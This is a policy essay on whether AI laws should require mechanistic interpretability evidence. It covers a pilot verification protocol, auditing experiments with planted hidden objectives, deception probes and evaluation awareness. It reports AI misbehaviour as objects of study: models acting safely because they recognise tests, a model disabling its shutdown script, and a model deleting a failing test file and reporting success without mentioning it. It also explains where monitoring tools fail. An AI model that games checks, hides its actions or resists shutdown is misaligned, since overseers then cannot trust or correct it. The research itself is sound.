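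A tester who uses white-box access to reduce a model's awareness of being tested still judges the model by its behaviour, so no regulator has to decide which pattern of activations counts as safe. Such access can therefore improve today's tests even if nobody ever learns to rule out a hidden objective by examining a model's internals.

### One refusal claim through the pilot

Somebody has to try using internal evidence to find out how useful it is to a regulator. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot with six elements, P1 to P6, specified precisely enough for two laboratories to run it independently. It would extend the access that developers already give to evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an American non-profit. Suppose a developer wants to tell the European AI Office that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon.

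Under P1, a claim must state that the model reliably does some specific thing in a specific context. An outside verifier must be able to decide whether the claim is true using prompts the developer has not seen. A developer could claim that "the model refuses detailed requests for help with synthesising bioweapons", but not that "the model is safe". This rule makes the pilot workable, but it also seems to exclude the claim that matters most in this debate, because nobody has a set of prompts that can show whether a commercial model has a hidden objective.

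Under P2 the developer supplies its ordinary refusal statistics and three kinds of internal evidence. The first is a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether the model should refuse a prompt. It might separate requests for weapons from a student's questions about viruses. The second is an activation-patching result that identifies components the refusals depend on. If the developer disables them, the model should start to comply.

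The last kind of evidence is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The developer has to show that the probe's direction, or the circuit behind the refusals, emerged during that training. Otherwise the probe might only be detecting the model's ability to recognise that a conversation is about biology, which it had before safety training. Even an honest developer could have trouble showing this, because a model may learn to recognise dangerous requests from its general training data, and safety training may only connect that recognition to a refusal. The developer would then have to find the new connection, which is harder than training a probe.

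Under P3, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores before the evaluation starts. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, disabling the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive. The developer and the verifier can agree to raise these minimums but not to lower them.

The protocol's thresholds need more work. Seth and Sankarapu base the probe's minimum score on experiments in detecting deception, which may be easier or harder than recognising dangerous requests. The protocol also requires the refusal rate to fall by 1.5 standard deviations when the components are disabled, but it doesn't define the standard deviation. Suppose the model refuses 98% of the verifier's prompts. If the standard deviation measures how much the refusal rate varies between batches of prompts, and that is typically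 two percentage points, the rate only has to fall to 95%. But if it is the standard deviation for individual answers, it is √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, and the rate has to fall by 21 points, to 77%. A three-point drop would be weak evidence that the developer had found the mechanism behind the refusals, and a 21-point drop would be much stronger evidence.

Under P4, the verifier reproduces all three results in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read or copy. The weights and training data stay inside. The verifier follows the developer's published code and logs any deviation. This can catch invented or irreproducible results, but a verifier who runs the developer's analysis may reproduce its mistakes.

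P5 fixes the computing budget in advance, for example at one day on an Nvidia H100 chip or the equivalent. Seth and Sankarapu want to stop developers from gradually raising the budget, and verifiers from searching until they find a failure. One chip-day is very little for a large model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes. It would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte H100s, which together would use up the budget in about two hours.

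Finally, P6 requires the verifier to publish a structured report whatever the outcome. If the probe and the patching result met their minimum thresholds but the before-and-after comparison did not, the verifier would report that the evidence was partially reproduced, and include the thresholds and the record of the attempt.

Even a complete success would leave the developer's claim open to doubt. It would usefully show that the model's refusals depend on a mechanism that safety training produced, but a clever prompt might still get round that mechanism. Seth and Sankarapu warn against treating "the probe reproduced" as "the property is verified".

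### What they think is feasible

Seth and Sankarapu believe developers and verifiers could already run probes and smaller-scale patching inside secure environments, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with 405 billion weights or more is still an aspiration, because secure hardware can't run them without prohibitive overheads. Before-and-after comparisons that require the model from before safety training are also still an aspiration, because companies are reluctant to share that model for competitive reasons.

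A pilot that started now would therefore mostly test models smaller than the ones legislators worry about, often without one of the three kinds of evidence. It would still give regulators experience in writing claims and thresholds, and would show whether two laboratories get the same answer. Seth and Sankarapu's target for 2028 is a 72-hour audit in a secure environment, leading to a certificate that a developer could include in its submission under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The certificate would report the probe's score and the effect of disabling the components, but their description doesn't mention the before-and-after comparison.

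For now, they would change only what the law says about evidence. Legal texts should state what behavioural tests can establish, and should separate claims about measurable abilities from claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. If the pilot failed to make mechanistic evidence reproducible, they think governments should narrow the claims developers are asked to support rather than accept a weaker substitute for that evidence.

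They also name three findings that would make them substantially revise their position if they emerged over two to three years. One is that behavioural tests alone routinely catch hidden objectives. Another is that, in pilots, the three kinds of internal evidence prove no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling a well-aligned model from a sophisticated misaligned one. The refusal example could not settle this second question, because researchers would need models they already knew were misaligned, probably from having planted the misalignment themselves.

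The last condition is that developers routinely support absence claims under laws like SB 53 with evidence about their procedures, and that oversight bodies accept this evidence as sufficient. This condition is odd because a regulator can accept inadequate evidence, and Seth and Sankarapu themselves complain that governments do so now. All three conditions, if met, would weaken the case for mechanistic evidence, so supporters of a mandate could fairly ask what result would strengthen it enough to justify a law.

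### Who decides what outsiders see

A voluntary scheme lets developers choose what to show. A developer could enter the pilot with a claim it knew would pass, such as refusing crude requests for weapons, and offer nothing about deception. A developer with worse results could stay out. Amodei concedes a similar point about Anthropic's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

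Seth and Sankarapu's rules deal with part of this. The verifier controls the test prompts, the floors are outside the contract, and failures become public. A developer therefore can't drop a claim after seeing the result, though it can avoid making the claim at all. Anthropic's framework would partly address omissions by having the independent evaluator publish a judgement on whether the developer's report and its redactions were adequate. Anthropic also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one.

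None of this helps much if the developer can ignore the findings. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research welcomes the companies' commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

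The best reply is that the law can make access compulsory. The methods are too immature for deployment to depend on a probe's score, but that does not justify letting a developer refuse to have its model probed. A law could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, share activations and publish trial results, with penalties for obstruction, without setting a pass mark. Amodei has moved in this direction, and wants governments to require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies because a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

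Compulsory access would not solve the problem of time. Seth and Sankarapu's conditions would take until 2028 or 2029 to test, and Amodei hopes that slowing AI development could give alignment work "an extra year or two". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If he is right, even a well-designed programme of trials could produce results only after developers had deployed the models it was meant to help regulators judge.

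## The case against making mechanistic evidence the deciding condition

The third group in this debate doubts that deployment should ever depend on an internal test, whereas people who favour trials hope such tests will eventually be good enough for the law to rely on. Some in the third group think an internal test measures the wrong thing. Others work on interpretability themselves and don't expect it to become reliable enough.

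In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that mechanistic evidence can reveal failures that benchmarks miss, which they call the open-box principle. They argue that it is a fallacy to make such evidence the deciding condition for deployment, because how a model works is a different question from whether a regulator should let somebody use it. A bank might understand its credit model perfectly and still give rejected customers no way to appeal. A proof-checking program can reject a model's bad mathematical proofs even if nobody understands how the model works.

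### Permission for a use, not for a model

Konrad and colleagues want regulators to authorise particular deployments in particular domains, rather than models in general. Their main evidence is that models' abilities are uneven. In a field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI were more productive and did better work on many tasks. But on one complex managerial task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. A single verdict on the AI would therefore not have suited all these tasks.

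Opponents also compare models with human experts. A medical board licenses surgeons on the basis of exams and supervised practice, and afterwards relies on monitoring, malpractice liability and the power to withdraw the licence. The exams may include questions about how a disease works, but they don't test how a surgeon's neurons produce a decision. Konrad and colleagues argue that requiring that kind of explanation for AI applies a different standard, not a stricter version of the usual one.

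*Trust in AI* (2022) had already gone further, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the black box is both necessary and sufficient. But a deceptive model could win people's trust through such interactions without deserving it. Konrad and colleagues require much more than satisfactory interactions.

### Six components, of which the weakest decides

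Their proposed measure, Verification Coverage, has six components. Each scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

A single zero is therefore enough to withhold permission. A score of 1 only allows the authorities to consider the deployment.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to flag possible strokes on brain scans.

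| Component | Question | The hospital's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls inside the authorised domain? | 97% of logged requests are adult brain scans | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can anybody check the outputs? | Radiologists can compare them with later diagnoses | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anybody detect failures after release? | There is no monitoring plan | 0 |
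| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The hospital is | 1 |
| Contestability | Can patients get reasons and appeal? | They can request a second reading | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Are there triggers for withdrawing the model? | The medical director must suspend it if it misses more than 5% of strokes | 1 |

The overall score is the minimum, which is 0, so the hospital can't deploy the model even though the average is 83%. This seems right, because the rule for suspending the model is useless if nobody is counting the strokes it misses. A sound plan for monitoring the model's results would raise the overall score to 1, while a complete explanation of how the model recognises a stroke would leave it at 0.

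If applied strictly, the rule would disrupt much existing practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, of which only 62 had a prospective study for monitoring them after release. They accept that a missing monitoring plan would block authorisation under their rule. They also grade the existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and every field has at least one low grade.

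The grades are meant as a diagnosis, not a legal judgement. They don't specify how a medium grade would convert to a 0 or a 1, or what share of requests must fall inside the domain, so somebody would have to set pass marks here too. But a hospital can already check whether it has a monitoring plan, whereas no developer can yet establish that its model has no hidden objective.

### Risks that belong to no single use

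The stroke model has only one task, but Konrad and colleagues would treat general-purpose models in the same way, since training a model for many purposes does not permit anyone to use it for all of them. Any company that built a model into a consequential service would be its "deployer of record" and would have to satisfy the six components for that service. The same model might be allowed to draft letters but forbidden to diagnose patients by itself. For agents that work in many steps, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly predicts that compliance will depend on records of inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes more than on the model's account of its reasoning.

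Authorising each use separately works well when the danger comes from that use, but badly for the dangers that frontier laws mostly address. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon will not apply for authorisation. A developer's own chatbot has no obvious domain, and if its domain is defined as whatever users ask, domain coverage is always 100% and is useless as a test. If a model had a hidden objective, that objective would be present in every hospital and bank that used the model, and a thousand deployers might each check their own service and find nothing wrong.

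The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, separate from the duties that Article 55 puts on model developers. Konrad and colleagues' argument is convincing for the rules on uses but much weaker for Article 55.

A regulator could also judge a whole model by requiring a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. Mechanistic evidence could be one of several kinds of evidence for that argument, but it wouldn't be required. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for building safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage, with little guidance on how to use the results of risk analysis in them.

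### How much the concession leaves

Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that mechanistic evidence is "necessary where it is the uniquely reliable signal". They still reject it as a universal condition, citing one clinical setting with a 53-point gap between detecting a hazard inside a model and correcting the model's output.

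This gives supporters of a mandate most of what they want. Their case is about hidden objectives in frontier models, not stroke detectors, and even the British certificate would combine internal evidence with other kinds. Under Konrad and colleagues' own rule, strength elsewhere can't make up for a missing component. So if internal evidence is necessary for ruling out hidden objectives, a developer without it should not get permission. The gap between detection and correction does little to weaken this argument, because a regulator who detected a hidden objective could refuse permission without knowing how to remove the objective.

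The remaining dispute is mostly about whether internal evidence is reliable. If it isn't, the concession never applies, and regulators have no good evidence of either kind about hidden objectives. In domains where nobody can check a model's outputs, Konrad and colleagues would let the model support decisions by a named, accountable human, but not make consequential decisions by itself. The same principle, applied to hidden objectives, would rule out most autonomous agents based on frontier models, a step they do not propose.

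### Medicines that nobody can fully explain

The philosopher Alex John London compared AI with medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors already prescribe some treatments, such as lithium, that neither they nor researchers can explain.

American law allows the FDA to approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown. *Refusal to approve an NDA*, a federal regulation, lists 20 reasons for which the FDA may refuse a new drug application, and an unknown mechanism is not one of them. The reasons include unsafe test results, too little information to determine whether the drug is safe, and a lack of "substantial evidence" from well-controlled investigations that it works. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, this lack of evidence was one of the FDA's objections to a drug called Cothyrobal. Under the FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology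 Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), a company that does not know how its drug works must state this on the label.

Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug that the FDA first approved in 1999, states that the drug's precise mechanism is unknown. Researchers know that it binds to a brain protein called SV2A, and that related compounds that bind more strongly also tend to be better at preventing seizures in mice. But they don't know precisely how the drug works, so doctors rely on controlled trials. In those trials, 15% of adults who took it for partial-onset seizures reported sleepiness, compared with 8% of those on a placebo.

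Trials can find rarer harms too. Researchers who pooled 199 trials of 11 epilepsy drugs found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 0.43% of treated patients and 0.24% of those on a placebo, or about one extra case for every 530 patients. They did not need to know the cause to detect this, and the drugs did not all work the same way.

Monitoring can also partly make up for a missing explanation. According to its label, lithium carbonate, which the FDA first approved in 1970, can be toxic at doses close to the effective ones, so doctors should have prompt blood tests available before they start treatment.

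Stanford researcher Shah argues similarly in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* that "judicious testing should be enough" for medical AI. But Shah wants the law to require causal explanations when automated systems deny people jobs, bail or loans, to ensure the decisions are fair. That aim has little to do with whether a model is concealing something from its testers.

### A drug does not know it is in a trial

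A drug has the same chemistry inside a trial and outside it, but patients and doctors may behave differently if they know who is getting the placebo, so researchers usually hide this from both. Researchers testing an AI model would have to hide the test from the model itself, which is increasingly difficult. In one benchmark that Konrad and colleagues cite, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, not far below the human score of 0.92.

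*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the results of running Anthropic's existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to reduce the model's evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The steering removed only part of that awareness, so the true rate may be higher.

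An AI model might behave safely only while it is being tested, a problem drug regulators don't face with medicines. This is a serious objection to treating clean behavioural tests as if they were clinical trials, but it doesn't justify requiring a model's internal activations to meet a set threshold before deployment.

The comparison with surgeons holds up better against this objection. Surgeons know when they are being examined, and some no doubt behave worse afterwards. Licensing works anyway because an incompetent surgeon harms one patient at a time, and other people can notice the harm and stop the surgeon from operating. The same approach should work for AI when the harm is visible and limited. It offers much less protection against a model that runs in many copies at once, or one whose first serious failure is a catastrophe. A regulator also can't easily stop a model that has copied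 itself to computers outside its developer's control.

### Researchers who doubt that interpretability will give high assurance

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he rejected this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written in a personal capacity in May 2025. Barring a breakthrough, he expects neither internal nor behavioural methods to be highly reliable against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Researchers who find no deceptive circuit may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be sure. He thinks people who dismiss behavioural tests for their flaws often overlook equally deep problems with interpretability.

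He makes an exception for what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve, which he does not feel able to predict. He still wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, because it may catch things that other methods miss.

That December, his team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic" interpretability. Nanda (2025) writes that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments. The team now picks a concrete safety task and tries the simplest methods first.

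Researchers can sometimes investigate a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and guessed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

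*Trustworthy Agentic AI* also describes full understanding as far beyond current capabilities for agents on long tasks. But it treats finding the circuits behind particular dangers, such as following harmful instructions, as a realistic near-term goal. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring but work.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* predicts limits to how far anyone can explain a neural network, because networks are grown rather than designed. On the other side, one commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who insist on a foreseeable payoff will miss them. The team's post accepts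 that this might be true and says some of the field should keep doing open-ended work.

A portfolio is compatible with a law that requires developers to run probes and report the results, but much harder to reconcile with one under which a probe's score decides whether a model can be deployed. One reader of Nanda's May essay doubted that anyone could convince others that a model was deceptive without behavioural evidence. A regulator could face the same problem in court if a company challenged its decision to block a valuable model and the only evidence was a pattern of activations.

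### Writing today's methods into law

Nanda's team, one of the leading teams in the field, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then made them a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. Legislators who took expert advice that year might well have written the method into a bill. Companies would then still have been training autoencoders for the regulator when the law took effect, after the team had shifted its focus. Auditors and software firms whose business depended on the method would also have had a reason to oppose replacing it.

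A requirement can also push people towards poor methods. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* advises against requiring explanations of black-box medical models, because at present other models would have to produce them after the fact. Center for Data Innovation's *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* (2022) raised the problem of gaming while the EU was still working on its AI Act. Students who work out how an automated essay marker awards marks can write nonsense that scores well. If a statute named a specific probe, developers could game it in the same way.

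These are good reasons not to name a method or a score in a statute, but a law can require evidence without naming either. The American drug regulation allows the FDA to refuse an application that lacks adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. The methods can change without new legislation. With similar wording in an AI law, a developer might not have to supply any mechanistic evidence at first. Once a method had been shown to work, the regulator could refuse permission to a developer that declined to use it.

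*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) suggests that regulators should require empirical evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that it does. Detection alone might be enough for a decision about deployment. An agency would still have to decide when a method had become "reasonably applicable", and developers would have an interest in arguing that it had not.

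## Can present methods support the claims a law would ask about?

An agency deciding when an internal method was "reasonably applicable" would want to see it work on models with known faults. In most experiments of this kind, researchers plant a fault in a model, hide it from an investigator and count how often the investigator finds it. The results so far justify using internal methods alongside behavioural ones, but they fall well short of supporting a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

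### The objective that three of four teams found

In the best-known test, set up in 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a version of the company's Haiku 3.5 model on invented documents about an imaginary University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. For example, these graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective.

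Access to the training data seems to have been decisive in this apparent success for interpretability. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied" on it. When researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have been useful mostly for finding incriminating documents. If a hidden objective arose by accident, the training data probably wouldn't contain a document describing it.

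Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description *z* of a list of activations *h*, and the other tries to reconstruct *h* from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires a description to be true, and the tool often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes, and claims that recur at several points in the text, are more reliable.

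MPT Solutions' *Claude was always thinking ahead now we can read it* reports that AI agents with this tool found the hidden objective without the training data 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other internal tools. That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Success also depended on which layer of the model they read. At a layer just before the middle, the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned some of the biases but never the reward models behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

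### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One model with one objective is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with four training recipes. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Each recipe taught the behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then used one of two kinds of adversarial training to teach the model not to confess.

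The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
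| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the agent chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are behavioural. Each used a helper model to write a large and varied set of prompts, and without it the same techniques did no better than chat. These tools don't require access to the weights, but they require more access than a customer's chat window provides, so a law on access should cover them too. Steering towards honesty, a white-box method, made results worse. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

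Other internal tools did better, but only on some models. Among models that had learned from documents and received the weaker adversarial training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger adversarial training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training, and on these no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which training method best resembles that of a future frontier model. A model that competently hid an objective would presumably resemble the hard cases more than the easy ones.

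Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might have used the clue. The autoencoder did help in another case, where the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, up from one. Two of the behavioural tools raised that number to 15.

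All 56 models had something to find, so a regulator cannot use these success rates to estimate the rate of false alarms. An agent that makes ten guesses about a harmless model will make ten false accusations.

Behavioural methods also have weaknesses. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which investigators without access to a model's internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. *How to train your model organism* (2026), from October, reports an audit of clinical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Purely behavioural audits worked best where they were least needed, on models that mentioned the bias in their chain of thought (a correlation of 0.79).

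### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with behaviours that arose in ordinary use. An AI agent went through thousands of answers to mostly real user prompts, picked out surprising ones and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. It had relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

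This gave the researchers a large set of questions with known answers. They asked another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The agent always had the transcript, and in some cases it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The tools tested were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

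None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to optimise the prompts and settings. Yet all three had helped investigators in earlier experiments with planted faults.

Karvonen and colleagues have a convincing explanation. A planted fault often shows up as a concept that is active for no visible reason. For instance, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word may be active in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it. But with randomNum, the transcript already contained both the parameter names and the mistake. The agent needed evidence that one caused the other, and the tools rarely provided it. The natural language autoencoder's explanations explicitly included a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

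The experiment has two limits that matter for a law about hidden objectives. First, the agent could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The experiment therefore did not test activation patching and steering, the methods that come closest to establishing causes. Second, the behaviours had causes in the prompt. A hidden objective would be a lasting property of the weights and, like planted objectives, might well be active where the prompt gave no reason for it. The tools might therefore do better on a natural hidden objective than they did on randomNum, but a regulator could no longer assume that success with planted faults would carry over to natural ones.

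### Probes for deception, concepts and danger

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question, whether a probe can tell that a particular answer is deceptive. They trained linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions, using models with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest, but they were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion weights, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason step by step.

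The improvement with size is encouraging, though frontier models are much larger than any of these. Boxo and colleagues also located a direction that separated the two kinds of argument, removed it and looked for another. In some models they found nearly 100 such directions. This gives a probe many chances to detect deception, but a developer who removed only one direction could not claim to have removed the deception.

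Simple probes also did well in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared methods on 500 concepts in two small Gemma models. Each method had to decide whether a passage of text contained a given concept.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
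| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 |

A method that only counts words scored 0.914, so the task was not very demanding and the plain autoencoder's result looks poor. But the autoencoder improved greatly once the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, so many of the features were useful and their names were wrong or too shallow. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes a similar point about using autoencoders to change a model's behaviour. With features chosen and labelled under supervision, they came close to the score of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. This partly vindicates sparse autoencoders as a technique, but it doesn't help much with hidden objectives, because an auditor has no labelled examples of an objective that nobody knows about.

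The same benchmark shows that a method that detects a concept well can still be poor at controlling the model's output. On a scale from 0 to 2 for making a model write about a concept, asking the model to do so scored 0.894, while using the linear probe's direction scored 0.098.

*Interpretability without actionability* tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous. The model's answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Konrad and colleagues cite the 53-point gap between these figures as an argument against a universal mandate.

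The gap is the difference between two numbers that measure different things. The AUROC describes how well the probe ranks cases, whereas 45.1% is the share of hazards that the answers flagged. That share also depended on a keyword search, which missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share to 72.9%, which would shrink the gap to 25 points.

The probe's score may also be inflated. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from American Medicaid patients. A classifier that used no medical information and only distinguished the physician's cases from the patients' messages would have an AUROC of (132/144 + 188/256)/2, or about 0.83.

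The attempts to correct the model are better evidence. The most successful one steered the model's activations and corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards, but made four of 65 correct answers wrong. The researchers also found 3,695 autoencoder features statistically associated with hazardous cases. They set the 20 strongest to levels typical of correct answers, and this changed none of the model's detections. A developer could therefore submit thousands of such associations to a regulator without having found anything that affects the model's behaviour.

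### Whether the model noticed the test

At present, internal methods are probably most useful for checking behavioural tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that researchers searched for evaluation awareness in the model's activations as well as in its text. They ran automated audits, discarded scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations just before each reply. They found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, and in most of those the model wrote nothing about it; another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions inside the company, the rate was about 0.3%, or seven turns in roughly 2,700.

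In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for a darknet market, and a simulated user asked it to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. But the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

The model might have refused a real customer too, so recognising a test doesn't prove that it behaved well only because it was being tested. To find out, the researchers took an earlier version of the model, suppressed three directions associated with being tested or watched, and repeated the audits. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and most of the increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to do harm. Deception scores barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with these directions suppressed, the model behaved better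 than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did in ordinary audits.

This is more reassuring than the earlier results for Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, which both misbehaved clearly more often when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. Researchers could suppress o3's awareness by editing its chain of thought, but that would not work on a model that recognises tests without writing about them, as Mythos Preview mostly did.

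Nobody can check directly whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their measure of recognition in Opus 4.6 by changing conditions that should affect it. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

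The measure is still crude. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any point referred to a test, so sampling more points would presumably have raised the rate. On a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model knows it is being tested.

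### When two methods disagree

Internal methods can give different answers about the same event. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the points in the transcript. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder showed features for breaking rules but nothing about grading.

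Anthropic believed the descriptions because they recurred so often, and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. Its simpler probe for evaluation awareness also agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Trusting the descriptions was reasonable, but a developer that wanted a clean result could have trusted the sparse autoencoder instead.

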